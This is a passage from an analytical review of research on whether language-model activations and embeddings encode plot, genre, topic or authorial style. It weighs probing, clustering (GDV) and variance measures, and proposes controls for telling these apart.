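| E5, a version of Mistral-7B tuned for text similarity | 73.7% | 33.2% |
| Sentence-T5 XXL | 95.0% | 67.3% |
| StoryEmb, trained on original names | 83.8% | 47.6% |
| StoryEmb, trained on replaced names | 94.6% | 82.6% |

Hatzel and Biemann built StoryEmb by training E5 further to place summaries of the same story close together. E5 itself lost more than half of its correct answers when the names changed, so much of its apparent recognition of stories was recognition of names. Training on replaced names largely fixed this, which shows that a model of this size can represent a story without relying on names. But models may not do so by default, since StoryEmb trained with the same method on the original names still lost 36 percentage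 points.

The doc2vec row suggests that the last column is not a reliable measure of plot. Doc2vec captures little about how events connect, yet it found the right work half the time with or without the names. Replacing the names left all other words in place. Two summaries of *Moby-Dick* will both mention a whale, a captain and a ship, whatever the captain's name, and that may be enough to pick them out among thousands. Shared vocabulary of this kind probably contributes even to the best model's 82.6%.

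Remakes and retellings are harder, because more than the names can change. On 266 summaries of films and their remakes, StoryEmb trained on replaced names found another version of the same film 83.3% of the time. Replacing the names in the summaries lowered this to 75.1%, and lowered E5's score from 49.4% to 22.8%. Hatzel and Biemann also collected 30 summaries of works that retell one another, some of which change the story considerably. Sentence-T5 did best on these, with 21 of 30 correct. StoryEmb got 18 when trained on original names and 17 when trained on replaced ones, and E5 got 11. With so few texts, these differences mean little, but Hatzel and Biemann suspect that the models used names to match the retellings, since retellings often keep them.

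*SemEval-2026 Task 4* comes closer to isolating plot. The task is to compare a summary of one work with summaries of two others and decide which of the two is more similar in its course of action, outcome and abstract theme, regardless of setting. The guidelines for the human judges give an example in which Anna loses her purse, and Dan finds it and returns it. In one candidate, Brian loses a backpack and eventually finds it himself. In the other, Alex loses an engagement ring while swimming, and Karen finds it and gives it back. The second is the better match, even though a purse is more like a backpack than like a ring.

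The organizers made the test difficult by keeping only cases on which two language models had disagreed. Choosing the candidate with more words in common gave the right answer in 56.3% of cases, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. E5 reached 66.8% by comparing vectors. The best system that compared vectors reached 72%, and the best that could consider all three texts together reached 78%, about the same as the organizers' estimate for a single human judge.

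Embedding models therefore capture some similarities in plot that word overlap misses, even when the events happen to different people in different places. But the winning vector system first extracted a description of the course of action from each summary and embedded only that, which suggests that the other material can interfere. One participating team blamed many of its errors on misleading overlap in wording. The people who judged the stories often disagreed, so the labels are also uncertain.

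The organizers also checked, for each submitted system, whether each summary's five nearest neighbors shared its genre. Systems that judged plots better tended to place stories of the same genre together, with a correlation of 0.67. Because every text was a short summary, this result concerns the part of genre that lies in the events, such as the crime and its solution in a detective story, and not the difference between, say, a news report and a children's story. When genre is a matter of events, a model that groups texts by plot will also group them by genre to some extent, so content and genre are not really competing explanations.

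One could test which kind of content BERT's clusters reflect by using complete short stories instead of openings and having several models retell each story with the same events but new names and a new setting. If the versions of each story still formed a compact cluster, plot would be the likely cause. If the clusters disappeared, the 2025 result would mainly reflect recurring names and things.

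## Is it genre, or the words that come with it?

In the fable experiment, GPT-4 introduced each genre and its typical vocabulary in the same step. The science fiction versions could therefore lie close together because of their genre or because of the words they share.

One way to tell the explanations apart is to keep the vocabulary fixed while changing the genre. Suppose the town mouse moves to a space station in every version, so that the children's story, the mystery and the comedy all mention airlocks and rations. The children's stories should still lie closer to one another than to the mysteries if the activations reflect genre, but the text types should no longer separate if the activations reflect vocabulary. Another test is whether a probe trained on science fiction about space travel also recognizes a story about cloning. It should if it has learned the genre, but not if it has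 learned a list of space words.

"Vocabulary" includes both words that belong to the setting, such as "airlock", and features of how a story is told, such as short words and frequent pronouns. A children's story needs simple words to be a children's story, so a fair test would keep the setting words fixed and let the rest vary.

Even this would be too strict for some definitions of genre. In *Computational thematics*, Sobchuk and Šeļa (2023) chose four genres of novel by plot and setting, and they list space, the future and technology as the recurring elements of science fiction. By that definition, a cluster that depends on mentions of spaceships is a genre cluster. The confound matters more for the BERT papers' claim that the model responds to how a story is told.

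### How far word counts go

Sobchuk and Šeļa also show how well simple word counts can separate genres. They took 200 novels from 1950 to 1999, 50 each of detective fiction, fantasy, romance and science fiction, with about 30 authors per genre. An algorithm sorted samples of the novels into four groups without access to the labels. They then compared the groups with the real genres using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Sorting by counts of the 10,000 most frequent words reached a median of 0.665, and the best method, which used doc2vec, reached 0.703.

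Those scores depended on which words the researchers kept. Word counts did much worse when they removed only the 100 most frequent words. They did well when the researchers also removed names and kept only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Replacing rare words with more common synonyms made little further difference. The genre signal in these novels therefore lies mostly in ordinary content words, which are exactly the words that a new setting brings into a fable. (A novel supplies far more words to count than a fable does, so the same method would be less reliable on Krauss and colleagues' texts.)

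Words are a less dependable guide to the broader categories of web text. In *Exploring the role of lexis and grammar for the stable identification*, Laippala, Egbert and colleagues (2021) studied the Corpus of Online Registers of English (CORE). It contains nearly 50,000 documents from the open web, with labels such as news report and personal blog. They trained a classifier 100 times on different parts of the corpus, keeping the mix of registers constant while topics and styles varied. The results were more stable when the classifier used grammatical information as well as words, though the contribution of each varied by register. The researchers also cite earlier experiments in which classifiers that relied on words or strings of characters learned the topics of the training texts instead of their registers.

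### Probes on Mistral-7B

In November 2025, Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether probes could identify the category of a text from the activations of Mistral-7B. For the first of their two datasets, they wrote 68 prompts meant to elicit different kinds of text and had the chat version of Mistral generate more, for a total of 669. Mistral answered each prompt in up to 500 tokens. GPT-4 Turbo then split the answers into chunks, mostly paragraphs, and labeled each chunk as instructional, explanatory, speech, narrative or code. People reviewed the labels and removed mislabeled chunks.

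The paper reports 3,914 chunks in total, but its counts for the five categories add up to 3,238. The remaining 676 may be chunks that GPT-4 labeled "other", as its instructions allowed, or that the reviewers removed.

The second dataset was CORE, and the researchers merged its many fine categories into eight. The largest had 6,992 news reports and the smallest had 214 instructional texts. For both datasets, they averaged Mistral's activations over the tokens of each text and trained several standard classifiers on the averages at each layer. The best macro F1 was 0.98 on the synthetic chunks and 0.71 on CORE, and scores rose with layer depth.

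The paper also plots samples of both datasets in two dimensions, using vectors from a separate embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B. The synthetic chunks grouped partly by category, while the CORE categories overlapped heavily. Because the vectors came from another model, the plots don't show how Mistral arranges the texts, but they do suggest that the CORE categories are harder to tell apart in general. The paper attributes the lower F1 on CORE to this difficulty and to the larger number of classes. Rare classes may also have contributed, since a 20% test set would contain only about 43 instructional texts.

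The synthetic categories differ in many ways besides genre, so the score of 0.98 is weaker evidence of grouping by genre than it seems. Code contains braces and semicolons that rarely occur in stories. The prompts also tie subject to category. For example, one is for a tale about a machine that predicts the future, and another is for a C++ class that represents a geometric shape. Unlike the fable grid, the procedure never gives every category the same subject.

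A probe could also have used words that recur within a single answer. Each prompt produced about six chunks on average, and the paper mentions no rule for keeping chunks of the same answer together when splitting them into training and test sets. The hero of the tale about the machine is called Archimedes, and his name occurs in four narrative chunks and one explanatory one. If some of these chunks were in the training set and the rest in the test set, a probe could have used the name to guess "narrative".

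A classifier that doesn't use a language model can reach a similar level on CORE. Laippala and colleagues trained one on words and grammatical features, and it reached an F1 of 74.5% on 26 registers. The two results are not directly comparable because the categories, texts and scoring differ. Determining how much Mistral's activations add beyond the words themselves would require a word-count classifier trained on the same eight categories.

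### What a random network preserves

Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues did include one control, the copy of Mistral-7B with random parameters. The real model did better on both datasets, which they took to mean that its probes used true representations instead of spurious correlations. The paper plots the control's scores as curves but doesn't give the numbers.

The team was more doubtful in an informal account of the project. They wrote that the random network's probes did much worse than the real ones but still beat chance, yet they also called the gap "surprisingly small", which is somewhat inconsistent. They suspected that the probes relied more on spurious correlations than on meaning. They also reported the two scores the other way round, with 98% for CORE and 71% for the synthetic chunks. The paper is more likely to be right, since it explains why CORE was harder and its plots show more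 overlap for CORE.

A random network can do better than chance because random weights scramble the words without erasing them. In an untrained model, each token in the vocabulary starts out with its own random vector, and every occurrence of that token gets the same one. Suppose that token w has the vector e(w), scaled to length 1, and makes up a fraction f(w) of a text. The average input vector for the text is then

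h = Σ f(w) · e(w)

which is a word count in another form. To recover the count for a particular token, one can multiply h by that token's vector, number by number, and add up the results. The token's own contribution is f(w). The other tokens contribute only a little noise, because random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular.

Mistral-7B uses 4,096 numbers per token, so the dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. In a chunk of 100 different tokens, each makes up 0.01 of the chunk, and the noise from the other 99 comes to about 0.0016. The signal from a single brace or "Archimedes" is therefore about six times the noise level. A probe only needs to find a direction along which the typical words of one category add up, without identifying individual words.

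The number of tokens in a chunk also affects its average vector. The average of n nearly perpendicular vectors has a length of about 1/√n, so the average for a chunk of 25 different tokens is about twice as long as the average for a chunk of 100. Some classifiers can use this difference.

The later layers of a random network transform the vectors further, but each layer adds its output to what is already there, so much of the input survives. *No Training Required* (2019) deliberately used a simpler untrained encoder, which multiplied word vectors by a random matrix and then pooled them into sentence vectors. According to *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), probes on representations from random models do surprisingly well at both word and sentence tasks.

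Results from sparse autoencoders are similar. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that the interpretable features from randomized models tend to respond to specific single tokens, while the middle and later layers of trained models also yield features for more abstract concepts. An untrained network may even make its input look more orderly. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders could describe word vectors more efficiently after the vectors passed through a small random network.

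The control therefore shows whether training added something useful, but it can't show that the improvement comes from genre. A random network gives "rocket" and "spaceship" unrelated vectors, so what a probe learns from one word doesn't help it with the other. A trained network gives them similar vectors. This alone would improve the probe's score on new texts, so the trained network could beat the random one even if it didn't represent genre.

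One of the paper's results suggests that the probes used more than individual words. Probes on Mistral did better in deeper layers, whereas *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that a word's identity is harder to read in a model's later layers than in its early ones. If the probes relied only on which words occurred, they should have got worse with depth. The best scores are therefore unlikely to come from word identity alone, but the deeper layers could still be representing topic instead of genre.

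### Genre in single sentences

A better design would use real texts by many authors and remove particular clues to see which ones matter. Hicke and Mimno did this with sentences of 20 to 50 words from novels. Their genre dataset has 30 novels by 30 authors, published between 1726 and 2003, with six each of fantasy, historical fiction, horror, mystery and science fiction. Their authorship dataset has 81 novels by 27 authors. They kept one novel per genre and one per author out of the training data so they could test for genre and authorship apart from the traits of particular books.

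They fine-tuned four sizes of Flan-T5, a Google encoder-decoder model, and a compressed version of Llama-3 8B to name the genre or author of a sentence, and compared them with two methods based on word counts. Every method beat chance, including the word counts. The two largest models, Flan-T5 XL and Llama-3 8B, did best, with over 70% accuracy on the five genres and over 50% on the 27 authors. On the withheld novels, their accuracy fell to about 50% for genre (about 2.5 times chance) and about 24% for authors (about 6.5 times chance), so some of what the models had learned applied only to particular novels.

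A model could also get the genre right by recognizing the book and recalling its genre. Llama-3 8B may have done this for many of the books, since it named the author of 42% of the sentences in the genre dataset before any fine-tuning. Flan-T5 XL named the author of only four sentences (0.22%), yet it chose the right genre from a list of five 44% of the time, also without fine-tuning. It must have had some information about genre that didn't depend on recognizing the book.

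Hicke and Mimno then altered the test sentences from the withheld novels:

- Removing punctuation or capital letters slightly lowered the accuracy for authors. For genres, it made almost no difference or even helped.
- Masking names lowered accuracy by about 9% for Llama-3 8B and 4% for Flan-T5 XL, on average.
- Masking common function words such as "the" and "she" did more damage than any other change except shuffling the words. But masking the same number of randomly chosen words did even more, by about 8% for Llama-3 8B and 0.5% for Flan-T5 XL.

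The genre information in these sentences therefore does not come only from names, and less common words matter at least as much as function words. However, none of the changes removed the vocabulary typical of a genre. For example, masking "Nemo" but leaving "submarine" doesn't test whether the genre information depends on words like "submarine".

Some of Hicke and Mimno's results suggest that the models rely partly on vocabulary to identify genre. When Llama-3 8B chose the wrong genre, it rarely chose science fiction or historical fiction, the two genres with the largest vocabularies. The researchers suggest that these genres may use specialized terms, such as those for spaceships or duels, that seldom occur elsewhere. They also measured which input tokens received the most attention when Flan-T5 XL produced each label. For mystery, the distinctive tokens included "murder", "case" and "Holmes",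 and for fantasy they included "Alice". Some of these are names from particular books rather than words common across a genre.

### Why authors can be easier to describe and harder to cluster

Hicke and Mimno conclude that an author's style is easier to characterize than a genre's. They found more traits that distinguish authors, such as punctuation and the contexts in which an author uses particular words. Flan-T5 XL was also better at identifying authors whose word use differed more from the average (a correlation of 0.57), but they found no such relationship for genres. This comparison is weak because it covers 27 authors but only five genres. With five points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant.

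This conclusion is compatible with Banerjee and colleagues' finding that texts hardly cluster by author in BERT, because the two experiments measured different things. Fine-tuning teaches a model to use any cue that separates the authors, however small, but the GDV gives such cues no extra weight. Punctuation habits could therefore identify Dickens reliably and still barely affect the distance between two texts. Hicke and Mimno also used the authors' own sentences instead of imitations.

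The results may also explain why text types would cluster when authors do not. Hicke and Mimno suggest that genre consists more of broad topical trends than of fine details of language. A change of topic replaces many content words at once, so it should move a text further in the activations than a change in punctuation does. BERT could therefore show the contrast that Banerjee and colleagues propose, grouping science fiction retellings together but not imitations of Dickens, even if it were sensitive to genre only through topic.

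### What happens when the topic changes

If models identify genre partly by topic, they should do worse when the topic changes. Roussinov, Sharoff and Puchnina (2024), in *Controlling Out-of-Domain Gaps in LLMs for Genre Classification and Generated Text Detection*, tested this by prompting six chat models, but did not look at activations. They gave each model five examples of each of two genres, such as reviews and news, and asked it to classify new passages of 1,000 characters. The examples either had the same topic as the test passages, such as sport, or came from texts as unrelated to that topic as possible.

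The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would get 50%. In the last column, the models also received detailed instructions to judge by style, structure and purpose and to ignore topic.

| Model | Examples on the same topic | Examples on other topics | Other topics, with instructions to ignore topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 68.8 | 76.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
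| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 75.6 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 79.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75.6 | 64.4 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.2 | 60.8 | 63.2 |

Every model did worse when the topic changed, and GPT-4o lost more than 20 percentage points. Each figure comes from 250 answers (25 topics with ten passages each), so differences of two or three points could be chance, but the drops in the middle column are too large to be chance. An earlier, more informal test in *BERT Goes Off-Topic* (2023) found a larger drop for ChatGPT, from 83% to 42%.

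The instructions recovered about a third of the loss for GPT-4o and nearly three quarters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models evidently had information about genre that did not depend on topic, but did not use it by default when given only a few examples. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

Nobody seems to have used this design with probes on activations, although it would suit them well. Researchers could train a probe to tell reviews from news using texts about everything except sport, then test it on reviews and news about sport. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues did not test their probes on a topic left out of training, so their scores are closer to the first column of the table than to the second.

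### Style when the prompt stays the same

Another way to limit the influence of topic is to compare many answers to the same prompt. In *Sampling Reveals Style*, Mallavarapu and Gu (2026) sampled 30 answers to each of 20 prompts, one of which asks for a description of a silent, ancient library. They averaged the activations from the model's second-to-last layer over each answer and used PCA to find the two main directions of variation. They then pushed the model's activations both ways along each direction while it wrote new text, and used Llama-3 8B to compare the results and give each direction a one-word label, such as "formality".

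To judge the labels, they asked eight people to name the aspects of style they would like to control for each prompt. On Qwen3.5-4B, their strongest model, 72.8% of the labels matched something these people had requested.

The comparison with the text alone is the most direct evidence on the role of vocabulary. Mallavarapu and Gu ran the same 30 answers through a separate embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, and applied PCA to its vectors. Only 38.4% of the resulting labels matched a request, and the main directions mostly reflected the answers' length and shared words. The activations also recovered more of what people had asked for, 43.6% compared with 21.2% for the embeddings. The highest possible figure was about 51.7%.

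This suggests that some models' activations contain information about style beyond length and shared words. However, DeepSeek-7B-Chat's activations produced matching labels only 35.3% of the time, slightly worse than the text-only baseline. Mallavarapu and Gu found that formatting and structure dominated the main directions of this model's activations.

"Text-only" is also a misleading name for the baseline, because an embedding model is a language model with activations of its own. The comparison is between two kinds of network, and it may have been uneven. Qwen could write new text that exaggerated each direction, which probably made the differences easier to name, but an embedding model can't write text. Llama-3 8B was instructed to describe a stylistic difference and not to name the subject, so even a direction that reflected vocabulary could have received a stylistic label.

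Mallavarapu and Gu acknowledge that they did not control for length, variety of vocabulary or formatting in the activations. In their formality example, one end begins "Hey Team!" and the other "Greetings esteemed colleagues". These openings differ in style, but they also share no words. The experiment also varied style within a single kind of text, so it provides little evidence about whether fables would separate from news reports.

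### Controls for a convincing test

The fable experiment could address most of these problems by varying setting and text type separately. GPT-4 and several other models could retell ten fables in four types, such as a children's story, a mystery, a comedy and a news report, and in three settings, such as a farm, a city and a space station. That would make 120 texts per model. All versions with the same setting must include the same short list of setting words, so that "airlock" appears as often in the news report from the space station as in the children's story set there. Researchers could then calculate one GDV by text type and another by setting. Matching the texts for length and removing titles and stock openings would eliminate the simplest remaining clues.

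Researchers should also compute the same scores from word counts, to show how much of the grouping appears without a model. Sobchuk and Šeļa found that straight-line distance, which the GDV uses, was the worst of the measures they tried on word counts, and that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is designed for comparing proportions, was the best. A weak GDV for word counts could therefore make vocabulary look less important than it is, so researchers should report both measures.

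A random network would be a useful second baseline but, as with Mistral, it does not encode which words are related. A stricter baseline would keep the trained model's input vectors and randomize only the layers above them, as *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* did with ELMo, a language model older than BERT. Such a network still places "rocket" near "spaceship", but its layers have not been trained to combine words. If the full model separates the text types no better than this partly random network, its layers add nothing about genre beyond the meanings of individual words.

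The same paper recommends measuring how compactly a probe can encode the labels, in addition to how often it gets them right. Labels take fewer bits to encode when the probe can read them more easily from the activations. This measure differed greatly between trained and random models, so it might clarify the "surprisingly small" gap for Mistral.

Probes also need a stricter split between training and test data. All versions of a fable should be on the same side of the split, and so should all texts with the same setting. For example, a researcher could train a probe to recognize children's stories using the farm and city versions of seven fables, then test it on the space station versions of the other three. If the probe succeeded, and did clearly better than the same probe on the network with randomized layers, neither the setting nor the vocabulary of particular fables could explain the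 result.

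## Does weak clustering mean weak encoding?

A model's activations can encode a label even if texts don't cluster by it. For example, a few dimensions could encode the author of every text while all the others depend on the story. The texts would then cluster by story, but a probe that relies on the right dimensions could still identify every author. Banerjee and colleagues found that imitations of ten writers hardly clustered by author in BERT. They concluded that the model does not prominently encode authorial style, but this doesn't follow from the weak clustering.

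### Four texts in three dimensions

Suppose a model represents each text with three numbers, and we give it two stories, A and B, each in a plain and an ornate style. The first two numbers depend only on the story, and the third depends only on the style. After the GDV's scaling step, every value is +0.5 or −0.5.

| Text | Dimension 1 (story) | Dimension 2 (story) | Dimension 3 (style) |
|---|---|---|---|
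| Story A, plain | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Story A, ornate | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Story B, plain | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Story B, ornate | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Two versions of the same story differ in one dimension, so they are 1 apart. Two different stories in the same style differ in two dimensions and are √2 = 1.414 apart. Texts that differ in both story and style are √3 = 1.732 apart. The scores are therefore:

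GDV by story = (1 − 1.573) / 1.732 = −0.33

GDV by style = (1.414 − 1.366) / 1.732 = +0.03

Here 1.573 is the average of 1.414 and 1.732, and 1.366 is the average of 1 and 1.732. The sign of the third number correctly gives the style of every text, although someone looking only at the GDV would conclude that the model ignores style. In a set of four texts like this one, the GDV for style would fall below zero only if style took up more than 36% of the dimensions.

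The GDV depends on how many dimensions carry a label, not on how much variance the label causes. Suppose that before scaling, the story dimensions had values of ±1 and the style dimension ±50. Style would then account for 99.9% of the variance, and PCA would make it the first axis. Scaling removes this difference, so both GDVs would be the same as before.

In a real network, a label usually explains part of the variation in many dimensions. For two classes of equal size, let p be the share of variance that the label explains in the average dimension. Scaling sets each dimension's variance to 1/4, so the mean squared distance per dimension is (1 − p)/2 within a class and (1 + p)/2 between the classes. If individual distances stay close to these averages, then

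GDV ≈ √((1 − p)/2) − √((1 + p)/2) ≈ −0.7p

where the last step holds for small p. A label that explains 5% of the variance would therefore score only about −0.035. But if that 5% is spread over hundreds of fairly independent dimensions, a probe can add up the small differences and tell the classes apart almost every time.

### What a score near zero means for the ten authors

The ten-author dataset has 100 texts per author, ten for each story. Each text shares its story with 9 of the 99 other texts in its author's class (9.1%), and with 10 of the 100 texts in any other author's class (10%). As with the fables, this imbalance slightly raises the GDV by author when texts group by story. If the changes in style had no effect, the GDV would be slightly above zero, reaching about +0.007 if all versions of each story coincided.

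Banerjee and colleagues do not make this calculation, but their scores, "close to zero or slightly positive", match its prediction for a model that does not encode style. If the ten copies of each original are identical, the prediction changes a little, and such a model would score above zero only if different versions of one story were, on average, less than half as far apart as versions of different stories. The compact story clusters in the paper make that plausible.

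However, a model that encodes the author perfectly could get nearly the same score. Suppose some of BERT's 768 dimensions depend only on the author and the rest only on the story, and that the ten authors are equally far apart, as are the ten stories. (This takes at least nine dimensions for the authors and another nine for the stories.) The same kind of calculation gives the following values.

| Dimensions that carry the author | GDV by author |
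|---|---|
| 0 | +0.007 |
| 9 | −0.005 |
| 38 | −0.027 |
| 77 | −0.052 |

In every row except the first, a probe could identify the author of all 1,000 texts. Even the score for 38 dimensions would be hard to distinguish from zero on a plot that also shows the highly negative scores by story. This is an extreme case because real dimensions are noisier, but it shows that a GDV near zero only weakly limits how much BERT could encode about authors.

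A better test would be to score a linear probe on stories it was not trained on, but the paper does not include one. With 768 dimensions, a linear probe can fit almost any division of 1,000 texts into two groups, even a random one, so high accuracy on the training texts would not show that the activations encode genre.

### Accurate probes without clusters

BERT sometimes encodes a distinction clearly without forming clusters. In *Probing Internal Representations of Multi-Word Verbs in Large Language Models*, Kissane, Schilling and Krauss (2025) compared phrasal verbs such as "give up" with prepositional verbs such as "look at". They trained two linear classifiers on the activations of the main verb and tested them on nine verb combinations absent from the training data. Accuracy reached 0.99 in the middle layers, but the best GDV in any layer was −0.049. By the approximation above, this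 means the label explains about 7% of the variance in the average dimension. Accuracy and GDV were not significantly correlated across layers.

Both of Kissane and colleagues' classifiers were linear, so an accuracy of 0.99 means that a flat boundary separates nearly all the test examples. This contradicts their suggestion that the two kinds of verb may be separable only in a non-linear way. The difference is probably easy to locate but contributes little to the overall distances.

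*A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* found the same pattern with four grammatical constructions. In layer 2, where the constructions still overlapped on a two-dimensional map, probes identified them with more than 90% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. The best GDV in any layer was about −0.072. Single words may have helped the probes, since every example of one construction contains the word "way".

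Clustering measures other than the GDV can also miss a label that a probe can read. *Contextual Embedding Evidence for Main--Light Verb Distinctions in Urdu* (2026) studied seven Urdu verbs that can either carry the main meaning of a sentence or add a shade of meaning to another verb. In one of its models, a probe distinguished the two uses of *āyā* ("came") with an F1 of 0.987. When an algorithm sorted the same examples into two clusters without using the labels, the clusters showed essentially no agreement with the two uses (a score of −0.019).

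Schilling and colleagues preferred the GDV to accuracy because a probe's accuracy also depends on how the probe is trained. They found that the two measures were correlated in the last layer of networks that sort images. But those networks are trained to separate the same classes whose separation the GDV measures. BERT was not trained to separate Dickens from Poe, so there is less reason to expect the two measures to agree. *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models* reports both because accuracy does not show how far apart two groups lie.

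Similar evidence exists for authorial style. Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, examined models trained to recognize whether two scholarly passages have the same authors. The trained models all started from the same encoder and used the same texts, but compared passages differently. One averaged each passage into a single vector. Another matched each token to the most similar token in the other passage and added up the similarities.

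Linear probes could read features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words about equally well in all these models, at every layer. They could also read them in an off-the-shelf model with no training on authorship. But the model that compared averages placed only 12.1% of the passages by the same authors among its top 20 results, while the model that compared tokens placed 48.5%. Information about style can therefore be easy to read from activations even when distances between averaged vectors predict authorship poorly.

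### Telling Eliot from Woolf

*What's in a prompt?* provides the best evidence that differences between authors can be prominent in a generative model. The researchers cut novels into excerpts of equal length, ignoring sentence boundaries, and recorded the last token's activations after each layer of Llama 3.2 1B. A probe distinguished *Silas Marner* from *Mrs Dalloway* more than 90% of the time, but only with long enough excerpts and at deep enough layers, because the last token takes in information from the other tokens gradually. Three other small models, from Google, Qwen and Hugging Face, gave similar results.

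A small neural network trained as a probe identified which of 13 novels a text came from with 75% accuracy, compared with about 8% for guessing. One of the novels was in French, which presumably made it easy to identify. The probe confused books by the same author far more often than books by different authors.

The researchers then tested how many dimensions the probe needed. When they kept only the leading PCA directions, accuracy stopped improving after about 16, although the model has 2,048 dimensions. The differences between the books are therefore among the largest sources of variation, but they could still be invisible in a plot of the first two components, which is what most studies show.

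This does not contradict the result from the ten-author dataset. In a collection of only a few novels, the differences between the books are among the few large ones, so they are bound to rank high. *Silas Marner* also differs from Woolf's writing in subject as well as style, so the components that separate the books may reflect either or both.

To find out what the probe relied on, the researchers shuffled the tokens within each excerpt, either individually or in blocks. Accuracy stayed between 92% and 97% when they shuffled both novels the same way. It was 98% to 100% when they shuffled the novels differently, presumably because the probe could also detect the type of shuffling. The activations therefore reflect word order, but the probe didn't need it to tell Eliot from Woolf. The researchers conclude that the signal may lie more in word choice than in syntax.

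When Hicke and Mimno shuffled the words in their test sentences, Flan-T5 XL became worse than a simple word-count classifier at identifying both authors and genres. This result probably differs from the Llama one because their models had learned from intact sentences, whereas the Llama probes apparently trained on shuffled excerpts and could learn to rely on words alone. If so, the two results are compatible, since the words are enough to identify a book but a model trained on intact text also comes to depend on their order.

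Shuffling also doesn't remove any names. Three of the paper's 15 sample excerpts from *Silas Marner*, each 16 tokens long, contain a character's name, such as "Silas Marner" or "Mr. Macey". A fourth mentions a loom, and Silas is a weaver. The 64-token excerpts would contain such clues more often. The researchers acknowledge that names and subjects could reveal where a passage comes from, but they argue that style plays a part, citing the confusion between books by the same author as evidence. Repeating the test with the names masked would show how much of the 90% depends on them.

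Another of their tests used novels by Flaubert, Hugo and Zola. Probes trained to tell two of the novels apart in French did about as well on the English translations. Accuracy was 63% to 79% in French and 63% to 82% in English, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes can't have relied only on French words or sentence patterns. But a translation keeps the characters, places and events, so the result is at least as good evidence for content as for style.

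### How widely topic and style spread texts

How widely texts spread in the activation space is another measure of prominence. In *Embedding Style Beyond Topics*, Icard and colleagues measured this spread for Queneau's bus anecdote, Fénéon's news items and GPT-4o's rewrites of both. They found that topic affected the spread more than style did in most of the 12 embedding models.

That result shows how often topic had the larger effect, but not how much larger it was. The paper gives average distances from the center for only one model, all-MiniLM-L12-v2. In that model, texts that varied in both topic and style spread most widely, followed by texts that varied only in topic, then texts that varied only in style, and finally texts that varied in neither. All the differences were statistically significant, so topic and style both had an effect, and topic had the larger one.

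The size of such a gap depends partly on the choice of texts. If Fénéon had written only about buses and trams, topic would have looked less important. There is also no common unit for comparing a change of topic, such as from a bus journey to a murder, with a change of style, such as from slang to formal prose.

The method may also distort the distances. Icard and colleagues first reduced each model's vectors to two dimensions with UMAP, a technique for mapping high-dimensional data. UMAP mostly preserves which texts are neighbors but stretches some distances and shrinks others, so texts may be more or less spread out on the map than in the model. The researchers averaged over 30 runs, which reduces random variation but not this distortion. They focused on two dimensions because their hypotheses held up best there. That choice favors the hypotheses somewhat, although five and ten dimensions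 gave weaker results in the same direction.

One of the 12 models, mistral-embed, shows how spread and clustering can disagree about style. When the researchers had an algorithm sort the texts into four clusters, each cluster corresponded fairly well to one of the four groups. Queneau's texts and their rewrites in Fénéon's manner tell the same anecdote, yet they mostly fell into different clusters. But Queneau's 73 styles did not make his texts spread more widely. They were significantly less spread out than the rewrites in a single style, in both languages. Style thus appears to matter by one measure and to have the opposite of the expected effect by the other. (GPT-4o wrote the rewrites, so the clusters may partly reflect the difference between human and machine writing.)

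The researchers also looked for features that could explain the effect of style on spread. The strongest correlations were 0.36 in French, for measures of readability and vocabulary, and −0.25 in English, for function words. Neither accounts for more than 13% of the variation.

### Three meanings of "most prominent"

When researchers call a feature the most prominent one in a model, they may mean that it causes the most variance, that texts cluster best by it, or that a probe can read it most easily. We have seen that a probe can easily read a label even when texts don't cluster by it. Variance can also be misleading, even as a guide to what a network computes.

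*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to answer two yes-or-no questions about its input. One answer was a simple linear function of the input, and the other was a complex non-linear function. The network answered both questions perfectly on new data. In the layer just before the output, the linear answer explained over 50% of the variance and the non-linear answer only about 5%. A PCA plot showed clear clusters for the linear answer but no visible effect of the non-linear one, although the network needed both.

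Part of the gap came from the order of learning, since networks tend to learn simple features first. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), Lampinen and colleagues trained the network on the hard feature first, and the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still dominated. They report similar biases in transformers, the type of network that includes BERT and Llama. The subject of a text may be an easy feature, because a few words often reveal it, while narrative manner may be a harder one. If so, subject would explain more variance than manner even in a model that had learned both equally well.

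With three labels, a different one can rank first under each of the three meanings. Suppose a model uses eight dimensions to represent a large set of texts. The texts cover two text types, two stories and two authors, and every combination is equally common.

- One dimension depends on text type. Its values are ±10, but one text in ten has the wrong sign.
- Six dimensions depend on the story. Their values are ±1, and one text in ten has the wrong sign in all six.
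- One dimension depends on the author. Its values are only ±0.5, but the sign is always right.

| Label | Share of variance explained | GDV | Best possible probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text type | 60% | −0.10 | 90% |
| Content | 4% | −0.40 | 90% |
| Author | 0.2% | −0.16 | 100% |

The texts with the wrong sign account for the rest of the variance. In the same activations, text type explains the most variance, content clusters most strongly, and author is the easiest label to read out.

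No published study has compared text type, content and author by spread, clustering and readability on the same texts. In embedding models, topic mostly accounts for more of the spread among texts than style does. In BERT, texts cluster far more by story than by author. The fables clustered only weakly, more by text type in the first layer and more by story in some later ones. The closest comparison of how well these properties can be read from activations is Hicke and Mimno's test on unseen novels, which covered genre and author but not story.

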